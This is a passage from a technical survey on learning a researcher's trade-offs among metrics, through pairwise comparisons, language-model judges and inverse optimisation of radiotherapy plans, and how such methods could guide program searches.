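where training also sets the positive number α. With α = 1, the loss is 1.4 if the network puts the chosen option 0.4 behind, 0.6 if it puts it 0.4 ahead, and zero once the lead reaches 1. The eight networks start from different random weights, and the spread of their predictions serves as the measure of uncertainty. Wang and colleagues first put the networks on a common scale, because multiplying every utility by ten would leave all the comparisons unchanged.

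The table shows how often each model predicted the preferred option in new pairs after training on 10 or 20 noisy comparisons.

| Problem | Metrics | Gaussian process (%) | Monotone networks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTLZ2 | 2 | 90 | 92 |
| VLMOP3 | 3 | 86 | 92 |
| ZDT1 | 2 | 92 | 96 |
| Vehicle safety | 3 | 82 | 86 |
| OSY | 8 | 82 | 88 |
| Car cab design | 9 | 84 | 96 |

The monotone networks were ahead on every problem. Wang and colleagues repeated the test 50 times and all the figures are multiples of two, so a two-point gap may amount to a single pair. The 12-point gap on the car cab problem is harder to dismiss. The networks took four to six seconds to train on a laptop processor, long enough for a person answering questions to notice, while the Gaussian process took less than half a second.

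In full optimisation runs, the networks also came closest to the best possible utility among the methods that had to learn the utility function, except on a problem whose true utility was a weighted sum, where a linear model did slightly better. Removing either the positive weights or the ensemble made the results worse. The networks beat the Gaussian process even without the positive weights, so monotonicity explains only part of their advantage.

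Wang and colleagues objected to a constant error rate because people are more likely to err when two options are close in utility. They instead added normal noise with a standard deviation of 0, 0.1 or 0.5 to the difference in utility, and the networks did better than the Gaussian process at all three levels. On the vehicle-safety problem, utilities span only about 0.6, so many answers were nearly random at the highest noise level. The Gaussian process deteriorated badly at that level, while the networks remained reasonably effective because the rule that more is better holds however unreliable the answers are.

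The rule does not suit every metric. Lin and colleagues give the examples of a material that should be neither too stiff nor too flexible and a drug whose concentration in the blood should stay near a target. They count their model's ability to learn such preferences as an advantage. In program search, running time and cost fit the rule well, but program length might not, since very short code can be as hard to read as very long code. If the researcher knows the target for such a metric, one remedy is to replace the metric with its distance from the target.

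A Gaussian process can also use some of this information. In *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making*, Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues (2018) added artificial comparisons in which each option lost to an imaginary one with the best value of every metric and beat another with the worst value of every metric. They also initially assumed that all metrics count equally. In simulations, this assumption helped during the first few questions but later hindered the model, so they removed it after five questions.

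### Options that do not exist

Lin and colleagues' method may show people outcomes that no experiment has produced. Wang and colleagues object that people may be disappointed if an option they preferred turns out to be unavailable, so they ask only about outcomes already observed. Zintgraf and colleagues had earlier made a similar argument, adding that unavailable options could bias the person and waste questions.

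The Gaussian process method performed worse when Wang and colleagues applied this restriction to it, though their networks outperformed even the unrestricted version. With only 16 or 32 tested designs, there may be no pair that isolates the trade-off in question. A hypothetical pair can set the exchange rate to a value where the model is uncertain.

### Steering a population

Bayesian optimisation usually tests designs one at a time or in small batches. Evolutionary methods, like program searches, maintain a population and improve it over many generations. *Direct Preference-Based Evolutionary Multi-Objective Optimization with Dueling Bandits* (Huang, Wang and Li, NeurIPS 2024) shows how comparisons can steer such a population without a utility function.

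The search runs normally for half of its generations, then divides the population into clusters of solutions with similar metrics, usually 8 to 18 of them. Grouping 100 solutions into ten clusters reduces the number of possible pairs from 4,950 to 45. The method treats each cluster as an option in a duelling bandit problem, where a learner repeatedly picks two options, observes which one wins and tries to find the option that beats the most others.

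For each question, the method selects one cluster that is likely to beat most of the others and a second that might beat the first. The person compares one random member of each. After up to 100 questions, the method compares where the winners and losers lie and fits a normal distribution to the preferred region.

One version then changes a single step of NSGA-II, a standard evolutionary method that sorts solutions into layers by dominance and fills the next generation from the top layer down. When only part of the last layer fits, this version keeps the members closest to the preferred region, rather than the most spread-out ones as NSGA-II normally does. Later sessions update the region, and the questions stop once it barely changes. This took fewer than ten sessions in the experiments.

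Huang and colleagues tested two versions of their method on 48 problems, including RNA sequence design and protein structure prediction. On the synthetic problems, their versions were best in 77 of 96 comparisons with three earlier methods. They report that a substitute based on preferential Bayesian optimisation did much worse when there were many metrics. However, they limited the substitute to ten questions per session after four initial ones, against 100 for their own method, so the test is weak evidence about which learns more from each answer.

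The simulated person in these experiments rates each solution by the height of a bell curve centred on a hidden target. Far from the target the curve is almost flat at zero, so the simulated person chooses almost at random between two solutions that are both far away. A real researcher could probably still say which of two bad load balancers is worse.

### When the candidates are programs

A vehicle design in these tests is a list of five numbers, and designs with similar numbers usually give similar results. Code has no such coordinates, and changing one line can make a program a hundred times slower or stop it from running. The first of Lin and colleagues' two models, which predicts the metrics of untested designs, would therefore be hard to use in a program search, and so would the rule that uses this model to choose the next test.

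The utility model carries over more easily, because its inputs are metrics. A search could pause, show the researcher pairs of measured programs chosen by EUBO, fit the utility function and use it as the score when selecting parents. The preferred region of Huang and colleagues could be used the same way if it were defined over metrics. Since a run may already have measured a hundred programs before the first question, restricting the questions to real programs should be less limiting than it was with 16 designs.

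A single early session is riskier here than in the tests because the search can speed programs up so much. The evolved load balancer was more than 400 times as fast as DeepSeek's. Choices among programs that take hundreds of milliseconds reveal little about how much balance the researcher would give up to cut the runtime from three milliseconds to two. The utility model should become more uncertain when the search reaches these faster programs, which could trigger another session.

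Researchers may also care about qualities that no metric captures, such as whether they understand the algorithm, and would then have to compare the code itself. Liang and colleagues interviewed eight engineers and graduate students who explored a finished program search with 50 candidates. One said that comparing code was tedious and that the thinking behind two solutions was hard to compare. Two participants, once they had noticed the short descriptions of what each edit was meant to do, found them the most helpful information.

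Liang and colleagues then built EvoMaestro, an interface that explains and compares programs in plain language. Users can suggest a change, merge two programs or ban one from becoming a parent. In a study with 12 people, the median workload rating was 3.08 with EvoMaestro and 4.25 with ShinkaEvolve's interface. The study did not measure whether the resulting programs were better, and the system does not infer a utility function from users' actions. A ban is still evidence of a preference, and a suggestion can convey information that a choice between two existing programs cannot. In a separate week-long trial, a co-author noticed that the best program used at most 20 of the 50 seconds allowed and told the system to keep searching until just before the limit. The next program scored about 1 per cent higher.

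### How many questions a person can answer

If only one weight, w, is unknown, every answer is correct, and each pair splits the remaining range of w in half, seven answers determine w to within 0.01. If one answer in ten is wrong, the same precision takes at least 13 answers on average. More comparisons are needed when there are more metrics or the utility function is more flexible, and also because real programs rarely provide a pair that splits the range in half. Lin and colleagues settled on 75 comparisons for up to nine metrics. The method of Huang and colleagues could use up to 900, with 100 in each of up to nine sessions.

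In the tests of all three optimisation methods, the answers that determined which method won came from a formula. But Lin and colleagues based their settings on five pilot studies in which data scientists and engineers at Meta compared outcomes with four to nine metrics. The average time per comparison ranged from 7.8 to 12.7 seconds across the pilots. About 10 per cent of answers were errors, though Lin and colleagues do not explain how they identified errors without knowing the true preferences. At that pace, 75 comparisons take 10 to 16 minutes and 900 take two to three hours. A language model could answer far more comparisons, if it could predict the researcher's preferences.

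Zintgraf and colleagues tested complete sessions with 50 online workers, who chose among job offers that differed in salary, days at home and length of probation. In one minute, participants made about 15 pairwise choices, or added 8 to 10 offers to a ranking or a set of groups. All three formats led to offers of similar quality, although ranking had done better in simulations. Most participants preferred ranking. The workers followed a description of someone else's preferences, so the researchers had a correct answer to measure against, but the workers did not have to work out what they wanted themselves. *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025) also assigned preferences to the 21 online workers in its study. They chose magazine covers to match a given balance of realism and vivid colour, either by comparing and ranking images or by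 setting limits on the two qualities.

A second test by Zintgraf and colleagues is the closest case to a researcher using a program search. Two traffic experts from the city of Amsterdam used their own judgement to choose among 75 traffic-light settings for a busy area, all on the Pareto front and described by 11 metrics for delays and queues. With pairwise comparisons, one expert stopped after 22 questions, at about 11 seconds each, and the other after 20, at about 8 seconds each, which matches the pace at Meta. Their comparisons led them to different settings, but they arrived at the same one when they ranked the options instead.

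At least one expert therefore chose a different setting in each format, though both experts had continued until they were satisfied. Two people are too few to show that ranking is more reliable, and what they learned in the first format may have affected their choices in the second. Both preferred ranking because it made the options easier to compare. Ranking keeps earlier options on the screen. In the pairwise format, an option that loses once does not return, even if the expert would have judged it differently after seeing more alternatives.

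## Letting a language model choose on the researcher's behalf

Once a program search has measured 100 programs, there are 4,950 pairs to compare. A researcher who took ten seconds per pair, about the pace of the engineers at Meta, would need almost 14 hours for all of them. The traffic experts in Amsterdam stopped after about 20 questions. A language model can keep comparing programs for as long as the search runs, but it can stand in for the researcher only if its choices resemble the researcher's.

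Three recent systems differ mainly in how much information they give the model about the person. Duel-Evolve gives it none, LISTEN gives it a written statement of priorities, and LILO gives it the person's answers to questions it generates during the optimisation.

### A model that compares its own work

*Duel-Evolve* (Karlekar, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) removes the score from the search. The language model that writes the candidates also compares them in pairs, and a Bradley–Terry model estimates each candidate's utility from the results. This utility belongs to the candidate itself rather than to its metrics, so the method can work without any measurements.

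Every candidate's utility starts with the same normal distribution, centred on zero. After each batch of comparisons, the method updates these distributions with the same kind of normal approximation that Lin and colleagues use. It chooses the next comparisons by Thompson sampling, drawing a random utility from each candidate's distribution and pairing the candidates with the highest draws. Suppose candidate A has an estimated utility of 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and a newer candidate B has an estimate of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.8. B's draw exceeds A's about 41 per cent of the time, so the method keeps comparing B even though its estimate is lower. A third candidate with an estimate of −1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3 would reach the top two in fewer than 1 per cent of draws.

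Similar draws select most of the parents, and recent candidates with uncertain utilities fill the other places. The next prompt contains the parents, their estimated utilities and an instruction to produce something better. A candidate drops out once an optimistic estimate of its utility falls below a cautious estimate of the best candidate's utility.

Language models often favour whichever option comes first, so the model judges every pair once in each order. If the two verdicts disagree, the method discards them.

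Karlekar and colleagues tested the method on 150 multiple-choice mathematics problems with a small open model, Gemma 3 4B, which wrote 12 new solutions in each of 150 generations. Accuracy rose from 57 to 90 per cent in the first ten generations and eventually reached 94 per cent, at least 20 percentage points above every alternative. On 99 competitive programming problems, with a larger version of Gemma, the method solved 37.4 per cent, over 12 percentage points more than GEPA, although the group stopped GEPA after 125 of 200 rounds because it was slow. Using the same pairwise judging to pick the best of many independent attempts also worked fairly well, so some of the gain came from selection rather than evolution. On the programming problems, all the iterative methods also received the results of a few public test cases, so the method relied on more than the model's preferences.

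Both tasks have right answers, and the model's preference is a guess about which solution is correct. But the right choice between a faster load balancer and one that spreads load more evenly depends on the researcher. Without information about the researcher, the model would apply whatever trade-off it learned in training.

Pooling many comparisons reduces the effect of independent errors, but it doesn't correct a consistent bias. If a judge is right 60 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, the majority of 25 judgements is right about 85 per cent of the time. If the judge consistently prefers confident explanations to correct ones, further judgements only make the wrong ranking look more certain, and reversing the order of the options doesn't remove the bias. Karlekar and colleagues warn that their method amplifies such biases, and a search that builds on the candidates the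 judge prefers will tend to produce more candidates that benefit from those biases.

### Turning stated priorities into a choice

*LISTEN to Your Preferences* (Jovine, Ye and colleagues, 2025) starts from a fixed list of options and a person's description of what matters to them, and compares two ways of using the description.

In LISTEN-U, the language model proposes a weight for each numerical metric. The algorithm rescales each metric from 0 to 1, computes the weighted sum for every option and shows the model the winner, with its metrics in their original units. The model then criticises this option and revises the weights. For example, if the winner is a cheap flight with two stops, the model can raise the weight on stops. The model never has to read the whole list, because the algorithm finds the best option for each set of weights.

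LISTEN-T has the language model pick a winner from each of several random batches of options, then choose among the winners. It uses no utility function, so it allows for preferences that no weighted sum can represent, but the best option may not be in any batch. If 24 batches each held 20 options from a list of 4,938, the person's favourite would be missing from all of them about nine times in ten.

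Jovine and colleagues tested both on flights, headphones and university exam timetables. For each task, an experienced person wrote down their priorities and ranked between 12 and 100 of the options. The researchers gave the algorithms only the written priorities and scored each algorithm by where its choice stood in the person's ranking. All options outside the ranking counted as equally bad, although the exam expert had ranked only 2 per cent of the timetables.

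The group introduced a measure called concordance to predict when a weighted sum would work. It is the fraction of 1,000 sets of random weights between −1 and 1 for which the highest-scoring option is also the person's favourite.

| Task | Options | Concordance | Result of LISTEN-U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam timetables | 4,938 | 0.001 | Best of all methods |
| Flights, Chicago to New York | 903 | 0.003 | Failed |
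| Flights, New York to Chicago | 800 | 0.005 | Similar to Chicago to New York |
| Headphones | 77 | 0.232 | Very good |
| Flights, Ithaca to Reston | 216 | 0.326 | Very good |

LISTEN-T beat random choice and an equally weighted average on every task. LISTEN-U often did even better, and it performed best on the exam timetables despite the lowest concordance. Jovine and colleagues attribute this to the repeated criticism, which they think can guide the weights to a good option even when the person's overall preferences are not linear.

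The definition of concordance may also explain the result. The exam data has 13 metrics, all of which should be low, and a random set of weights gives all 13 the right sign only about once in 8,000 draws. Nearly all the random functions therefore reward some kind of clash or overload that no registrar would want. A language model that reads the metrics' definitions can get the signs right at the first attempt. A concordance of 0.001 also means that one of the 1,000 functions ranked the expert's favourite first, so a weighted sum can select it.

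Concordance is more informative when the list of options stays the same. When Jovine and colleagues added strict requirements to the headphones request, including a firm budget, concordance fell from 0.232 to 0.053. LISTEN-U then did much worse, while LISTEN-T did about as well as before. A limit causes the same difficulty here as in the file-compression example, where no weight could select the compressor that met both requirements.

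In another test, the group removed the person's priorities and left only the metric definitions and a role for the model, such as university registrar. The choice of headphones became much worse, especially with LISTEN-U, but the choice of timetable barely changed. Most people want fewer exam clashes, so the model could guess that goal. In a program search, a model can probably guess that a load balancer should be fast, but not how much balance this researcher would give up for speed.

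### Questions and answers in plain language

A researcher may find it easier to react to results than to list all their priorities in advance. *LILO* (Kobalczyk, Lin and colleagues, 2026) lets the person respond in free text during Bayesian optimisation. Lin and others in the group helped develop EUBO, the rule for choosing comparisons described earlier.

A run begins with general questions about the person's goals. In each round, the method tests a batch of designs, and a language model writes questions about the results, such as which ones the person prefers or what should improve. The language model then uses all the answers so far to label which result the person would probably prefer in each of up to 64 pairs. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that accounts for uncertainty, learns from these labels and guides the choice of the next designs.

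One message from the researcher can settle many comparisons. The last three load balancers, P, Q and R, have balances of 0.70, 0.66 and 0.60 and speeds of 0.60, 0.90 and 0.95. If the researcher writes that balance must be at least 0.65 and that speed matters most beyond that, the order is Q, P, R. The same message settles many of the 4,950 possible pairs among 100 programs.

Kobalczyk and colleagues ran the method for eight rounds on ten combinations of a design problem and a utility function, including car safety, indoor climate and neural network design. With two answered questions per round, it found better designs than methods that received two error-free comparisons or two exact utility values, especially in the early rounds, though the other methods caught up later. In a separate test, a single message per round was as useful as 8 to 16 comparisons. The language model was more useful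 when it compared two results than when it scored each one from 0 to 1.

However, no human took part in the experiment, and a second language model made the decisions using a written description of the true utility function. The experiment therefore shows how much a message can convey when its author already knows the trade-off and can put it into words. The Berkeley group had struggled to decide how to trade balance against speed. A researcher in that position might confidently describe the wrong trade-off, and the model would apply it to every pair.

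LILO's Gaussian process predicts utility from a design's parameters, so in a program search the language model's labels would have to train a utility function over metrics instead. Free text could also cover qualities that have no metric, such as whether a colleague could maintain the code. In one experiment, Kobalczyk and colleagues used LILO to tune a system that summarises news articles, with the summaries themselves as the results to compare. LILO matched the best of the other methods, even when those methods received as much feedback as the test allowed.

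### How well models predict what people prefer

Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, asked models and software developers to choose the better of two pieces of code. They also introduced CodeFavor, a method for training small models to make such choices, partly from old and new versions of the same code. The models are now far out of date, but the comparison with people is still useful. The table gives the majority choice of three developers and the best result by any model in each category.

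| Basis for comparison | Pairs | Developers correct (%) | Best model correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 660 | 84.9 | 68.9 |
| Efficiency | 352 | 74.9 | 81.2 |
| Security | 207 | 59.7 | 99.5 |
| Developers' own preference | 145 | – | 71.7 |

The developers' low score on security comes mainly from ties. They rated 74 per cent of the pairs as equally secure, and each tie counted as half correct. When they did choose, they were correct about 87 per cent of the time.

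In the first three categories, a test, an instruction count or a security scanner determined the right answer. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (Yin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) likewise uses "human code preferences" to mean properties such as correctness, efficiency and conciseness. A program search can usually measure these properties by running or scanning the code, so it has little need for a model to judge them. Deciding how much each property should count is the difficult part.

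The last category is closer to that problem, because developers picked the code they would rather use. Liu and colleagues started with 309 tasks and kept only the 145 pairs on which the three developers did not contradict each other. Even on these clearer cases, the best model's choice differed from the developers' more than a quarter of the time.

Two CodeFavor models also judged correctness less accurately when Liu and colleagues left comments in the code. Accuracy fell from 63.0 to 59.1 per cent for one model and from 59.5 to 53.3 per cent for the other. They suggest that a reassuring comment can make faulty code look better. In a program search, a language model writes both the code and the comments, so removing the comments before judging the code is a sensible precaution.

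Newer models still have difficulty predicting expert judgement. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' labels on 60 per cent of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for other researchers. It was the only model to score above the range expected from guessing, and only narrowly. The lowest score was about 41 per cent.

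Ten researchers scored 135 proposals written by a language model, and their initial preferences agreed only 53 per cent of the time. Baig and colleagues then had them discuss the proposals in pairs and revise their scores. After discussion, agreement reached 68 per cent for judgements made with strong confidence. The final benchmark also required a gap of at least two points on a five-point scale, which raised agreement further. The 77 per cent therefore applies to unusually clear cases.

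Recordings of the discussions help to explain the disagreements. In 17 per cent of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal. In 23 per cent, the two disagreed on a factual question, such as how well a technique would generalise. In another 21 per cent, they gave different weights to importance, tractability and novelty or combined them differently. Rereading can correct a misreading and evidence can settle a factual question, but two careful researchers may never agree on the weights. A model that perfectly predicted the average researcher would therefore still be wrong about some individuals.

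The models had consistent biases as well. Reversing the order of two proposals changed the stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Hiding that question raised accuracy by 17 points, though the subset had only 18 pairs.

A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and Fable 5 wrote little and could not search the web. Fable 5 did improve with more effort, scoring 48 per cent at its lowest setting and 60 per cent at its highest.

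Models do much better when research is judged by its results. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models and 24 human experts open-ended research problems with a measurable score. Each model designed a series of experiments, which a separate coding agent carried out. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached the same scores as the best human attempts in less than half the computing time, though the uncertainty was large. A model used in a program search may likewise be excellent at raising a given score but poor at guessing which score the researcher would have chosen.

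### A guess that the researcher can correct

A language model's guess can still reduce the number of questions the researcher has to answer, if it is used only as a starting point. The model could read the problem description and supply the initial belief about the researcher's weights, and the researcher's choices would then override that belief where it was wrong.

The example with five possible weights on balance shows how this could work. The researcher picked Q over P and Q over R, and in a longer version picked Q four times in each pair. Suppose the true weight is 0.7. The table gives the probability assigned to 0.7 under different starting beliefs, each of which spreads any remaining probability evenly over the other weights.

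| Starting belief | After two answers | After eight answers |
|---|---|---|
| 20% on every weight | 30% | 56% |
| 60% on 0.7 (correct) | 72% | 88% |
| 60% on 0.1 (wrong) | 20% | 54% |
| 99% on 0.1 (wrong) | 1% | 13% |

A good guess helps more than the six extra answers. A moderately confident wrong guess does some harm at first, but eight answers almost remove its effect. An overconfident wrong guess is more dangerous because it would take many more answers to correct.

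Experiments give some support for starting this way. Kobalczyk and colleagues replaced LILO's random first batch of designs with suggestions from the language model, which had received a hint about good designs or an explanation of what the parameters and results meant. The search started from better designs and did better overall. On the engineering problems, the benefit came partly from the model's general knowledge, since the explanation did not point to any particular design. On the synthetic problems, the hints came from the best 10 per cent of 5,000 random designs, so the model received good advice, and the results do not show how much harm bad advice would do.

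The evidence that real choices correct a model is weaker. When Baig and colleagues added examples of researchers' preferences to the models' instructions, accuracy rose from 48 to 54 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol but fell from 51 to 41 per cent for Claude Opus 5. The models' explanations often relied on shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. Putting a few choices in the prompt is therefore not a reliable way to correct a model. With a separate utility function, each answer would at least change the estimate in a known way, but none of these studies tested one that combined a language model's guess with a real researcher's choices.

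Such a system would also need an estimate of how reliable the language model's answers are. Under the measure of information used earlier, about 18 answers that are each right 60 per cent of the time provide as much information as one that is right 90 per cent of the time, provided the errors are independent. A language model can easily supply 18 answers, but they will often share the same error because of its biases. Karlekar and colleagues suggest combining several models or calibrating the model's judgements against labelled examples.

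Calibration can take hours of the researcher's time. With 20 answers from the researcher, the margin of error on a model's agreement rate is more than 20 percentage points, so a model that agreed with 12 of them could be guessing or could be as good as the experts in *TASTE*. Distinguishing a 60 per cent agreement rate from chance takes roughly 100 comparisons. These take about 17 minutes if the researcher only has to compare metrics. If they have to read code, developers in the study by Liu and colleagues needed 7.8 minutes per pair, which would come to about 13 hours.

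## Reading the weights off a finished solution: radiotherapy plans

Researchers who don't have hours to compare programs may already have one they consider good. Inverse optimisation is a way to find the weights that would have made a given solution the best one available. It is best developed in radiotherapy, because hospitals keep the treatment plans that doctors have accepted.

### The planner's problem and its inverse

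Modern radiotherapy machines divide each beam into beamlets and control the intensity of each one. A prostate tumour needs a high dose, but the beams also reach the bladder, the rectum and the tops of the thigh bones (the femoral heads). A planner gives each organ a weight, and software finds the intensities with the lowest weighted sum of penalties. If the planner doesn't like the plan, they change the weights and run the software again.

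The software's task is called the forward problem. Chan and Lee (2017), in *Trade-off preservation in inverse multi-objective convex optimization*, write it as

minimise α₁f₁(x) + α₂f₂(x) + … + α₅f₅(x),

where x lists the beamlet intensities, about 400 per patient. Each f is the penalty for one healthy region: the bladder, the rectum, the two femoral heads and a ring of tissue around the tumour. The penalty adds up the squared excess dose over all the small cubes that make up the region. The bladder's threshold is 50 gray, so a cube that receives 53 gray adds 9 to the penalty and one that receives 60 adds 100. The tumour has no weight, because its dose has to stay between 78 and 81.9 gray in every plan.

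The inverse problem is to find the weights α that make an accepted plan optimal. At an optimum, no small permitted change can lower the weighted sum of penalties, so any reduction in one weighted penalty must raise the weighted sum of the others by at least as much. This condition gives a set of equations for the weights. The penalties and limits are convex, so the Pareto front has no dents like the one in the load-balancer example. Every plan on the front is therefore optimal for some set of weights.

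### Plans that miss the front

Accepted plans are rarely on the front of such a simplified problem, because planners usually work with more goals than the model includes and may adjust a plan by hand afterwards. When a plan is off the front, the equations have only one solution, in which every weight is zero and any plan is therefore optimal.

Chan, Craig and colleagues (2014), in *Generalized Inverse Multiobjective Optimization with Application to Cancer Therapy*, solved this for linear penalties by finding the weights that bring the plan as close as possible to optimal. Chan and Lee extended the method to curved penalties such as the squared excess. Given an accepted plan x̂, they look for the plan x and the smallest number ε such that

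fₖ(x) ≤ ε fₖ(x̂) for every k.

If ε is 0.8, the new plan cuts every penalty by at least a fifth. On a chart of the penalties, the method moves from the accepted plan straight towards the origin until it reaches the front, and the slope of the front at that point gives the weights. Chan and Lee call this trade-off preservation, because the penalties keep their proportions. If one penalty can fall further without raising the others, its weight is zero.

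An older method, by Keshavarz, Wang and Boyd, sets one weight to 1 to rule out the all-zero solution, then minimises the errors in the equations. Chan and Lee show the problem with this in a small example with two penalties, f₁ = 4x₁² + x₂² and f₂ = x₁² + 4x₂². The permitted points lie within a distance of 1 of (2, 2), and the accepted solution is (1.7, 1.3). The table also includes the result of the trade-off-preserving method, with the weights scaled to add up to 1.

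| Method | Weights | f₁ | f₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted solution | – | 13.25 | 9.65 |
| Older method, first weight set to 1 | 1, 0 | 7.24 | 11.91 |
| Older method, second weight set to 1 | 0, 1 | 11.91 | 7.24 |
| Trade-off preservation | 0.19, 0.81 | 10.18 | 7.42 |

The older method puts all the weight on whichever penalty the user picked for scaling, regardless of the accepted solution. Trade-off preservation lowers both penalties by 23 per cent.

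### What the accepted plans implied

An early test used a single prostate plan that planners had made with 15 objectives. *Determining objective function weights in prostate IMRT using inverse optimization* used only four objectives and recovered a rectum weight almost exactly three times the bladder weight, with negligible weights for the femoral heads. A new plan made with these weights was nearly identical to the original and met all the clinical criteria. Chan and colleagues also found that a few objectives with recovered weights could produce clinically acceptable treatments.

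Chan and Lee applied their method to 24 plans from the Princess Margaret Cancer Centre in Toronto. These are the weights for three of the patients.

| Region | Patient 1 | Patient 2 | Patient 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bladder | 0.014 | 0.932 | 0.471 |
| Rectum | 0.935 | 0.002 | 0.412 |
| Left femoral head | 0.002 | 0.012 | 0.008 |
| Right femoral head | 0.000 | 0.018 | 0.033 |
| Ring around tumour | 0.049 | 0.036 | 0.076 |
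| ε | 0.812 | 0.803 | 0.712 |

The bladder's weight is more than 60 times as high for patient 2 as for patient 1. This difference may reflect the patients' anatomy rather than how much the doctors cared about each bladder, because the weights describe the slope of the front near each plan, which depends on both. According to the values of ε, the model could cut most penalties by 19 to 29 per cent, but the original planners were also pursuing goals that the model leaves out.

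For patient 1, the older method with the bladder's weight set to 1 cut the bladder penalty by 35 per cent and raised the left femoral head's by 14 per cent. Its plan also broke the hospital's rule that less than half of the rectum may receive more than 50 gray. The plan from trade-off preservation was much closer to the accepted one for all four organs. Across the 24 patients, the variance of the ratios between new and old penalties averaged 0.004 with trade-off preservation and 0.938 with the older method. Trade-off preservation took half an hour per patient, compared with 23 seconds for the older method, but an approximate version reached a variance of 0.009 in under ten minutes.

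These tests show that the weights can reproduce the plan they came from. A new patient has no accepted plan to recover weights from, so the weights have to be predicted. Boutilier, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Models for predicting objective function weights in prostate cancer IMRT*, recovered weights for 315 treated patients and trained models to predict them from anatomy, including how far the bladder and rectum overlap the target area. An earlier abstract, *A Logistic Regression Model to Predict Objective Function Weights* (2014), recommends using such predictions as a starting point that planners can adapt to the patient.

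### One exemplar, several comparisons

The load balancers P, Q and R from the section on pairwise comparisons have balances of 0.70, 0.66 and 0.60 and speeds of 0.60, 0.90 and 0.95. Suppose the researcher names Q as an exemplar. If they could also have had P or R, they have in effect preferred Q to both, so w, the weight on balance, lies between 0.45 and 0.88, the same interval that the two comparisons gave. If the researcher had never seen R, we could only conclude that w is below 0.88.

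On a chart of balance and speed, w sets the slope of the lines of equal utility. Q is a corner of the front, and it is the best program when that slope lies between the slope of the line through Q and R and the slope of the line through Q and P. Moving from R to Q gains 0.06 of balance and loses 0.05 of speed, while moving from Q to P gains 0.04 of balance and loses 0.30 of speed. The exemplar therefore shows that a point of balance is worth between 0.83 and 7.5 points of speed.

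A smooth front has no corners, so only one line can touch it at a given plan without crossing it. A single radiotherapy plan can therefore determine a full set of weights when the penalties are curved. A program search has a finite list of programs, so an example from that list is usually consistent with a range of weights.

Choosing Q from 100 programs implies 99 comparisons, but with two metrics and no errors, at most two of them determine the range of possible weights. All 99 also come from a single judgement, so treating them as independent answers would greatly overstate the certainty of the result. A better choice model gives each program a probability proportional to exp(u/t), where u is its utility and t is the noise parameter. With two programs, this is the Bradley–Terry model. For a choice of Q from P, Q and R, with t = 0.03, the five possible weights used earlier have probabilities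 of 10, 17, 25, 30 and 19 per cent. The two noisy comparisons gave almost the same result.

### Exemplars from different problems

A second example from the same list adds little if the researcher names Q again, but an example from a different problem can narrow the range of possible weights. Suppose the researcher also balances the experts in another model and has these options.

| Program | Balance | Speed |
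|---|---|---|
| S | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| T | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| U | 0.65 | 0.64 |

Naming T means w lies between 0.29 and 0.67. Together with the first exemplar, this narrows the range to 0.45 to 0.67, half as wide as before. The corners of the two fronts have different angles, so each exemplar rules out weights that the other allows.

This works only if the researcher has the same trade-off in both problems. If the two ranges do not overlap, the trade-off might have changed, the researcher might have made a mistake, or a weighted sum might be the wrong kind of utility function.

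Some weights remain unknown however many exemplars there are. If every load balancer on both lists used the same amount of memory, a weight on memory would add the same amount to every score, so any value would fit. The software would still return a number, often zero, but it would come from the fitting method, not the researcher. Using that number in a later problem could lead to bad choices if the programs there differed in memory use. The negligible weights for the femoral heads need similar caution. They may only mean that sparing the femoral heads barely compromised the other goals in those plans, and a patient with a different anatomy could need a real trade-off.

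### When the exemplars disagree

When there are many examples, there may be no single set of weights that explains them all. One can treat the differences as noise and find the weights that fit best overall. Babier, Chan and colleagues develop this approach for linear problems in *Model Fitting in Generalized Inverse Linear Optimization* and apply it to radiotherapy.

Inferring weights from exemplars can fail badly when the exemplars come from people with different priorities. *Inferring Parameters Through Inverse Multiobjective Optimization* (Dong and Zeng, 2018) gives an example in which everyone wants to minimise two quantities, x₁ and x₂. The options form a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−0.2, 1.2) and (1.2, −0.2), and the Pareto front consists of the two sides that meet at (0, 0). Half of the people choose points on one of these sides and the rest choose points on the other, always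 in the half of the side farther from (0, 0).

The average choice is (0.375, 0.375), which lies inside the triangle and is optimal only if both weights are zero. If the method must pick a point on the edge of the triangle, the nearest is (0.5, 0.5), on the side opposite (0, 0). Only negative weights explain this point, and they would mean that people wanted both quantities to be large. Averaging the weights also fails. One group counts x₁ six times as much as x₂ and the other does the reverse, so the averaged weights are equal and predict (0, 0), which nobody chose.

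Dong and Zeng's method lets each decision have its own weights and measures the distance from that decision to the nearest point on the front. One of their algorithms builds on k-means clustering, which alternates between assigning observations to groups and moving the centre of each group. They prove that, under suitable conditions and with enough observations, the method can recover how preferences vary across the population. A research team could use this to check whether its members disagree about speed and balance, but it would still have to decide whose trade-off the search should follow.

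### Choosing the objectives as well as the weights

All these methods need someone to list the objectives first. Ajayi, Lee and Schaefer (2022), in *Objective Selection for Cancer Treatment*, tried to infer the list too. They started with 32 candidates and looked for about six that could explain the accepted plans. The candidates included the maximum dose to the bladder, the average excess above various thresholds and the evenness of the tumour dose.

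There are more than 900,000 ways to choose six objectives from 32. The main method is greedy. It starts with the single objective that fits best, then repeatedly adds whichever one improves the fit most, which requires solving at most 177 problems. The measure of fit is the relative gap, which is the accepted plan's weighted penalty divided by the lowest one possible with the same weights. A gap of 1.10 means the plan's penalty is 10 per cent higher than the lowest possible.

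For the first patient, the gap was 1.102 with all 32 objectives and 1.108 with the six that the greedy method chose. Random sets did much worse. The maximum dose to the bladder or to the rectum appeared in every selection.

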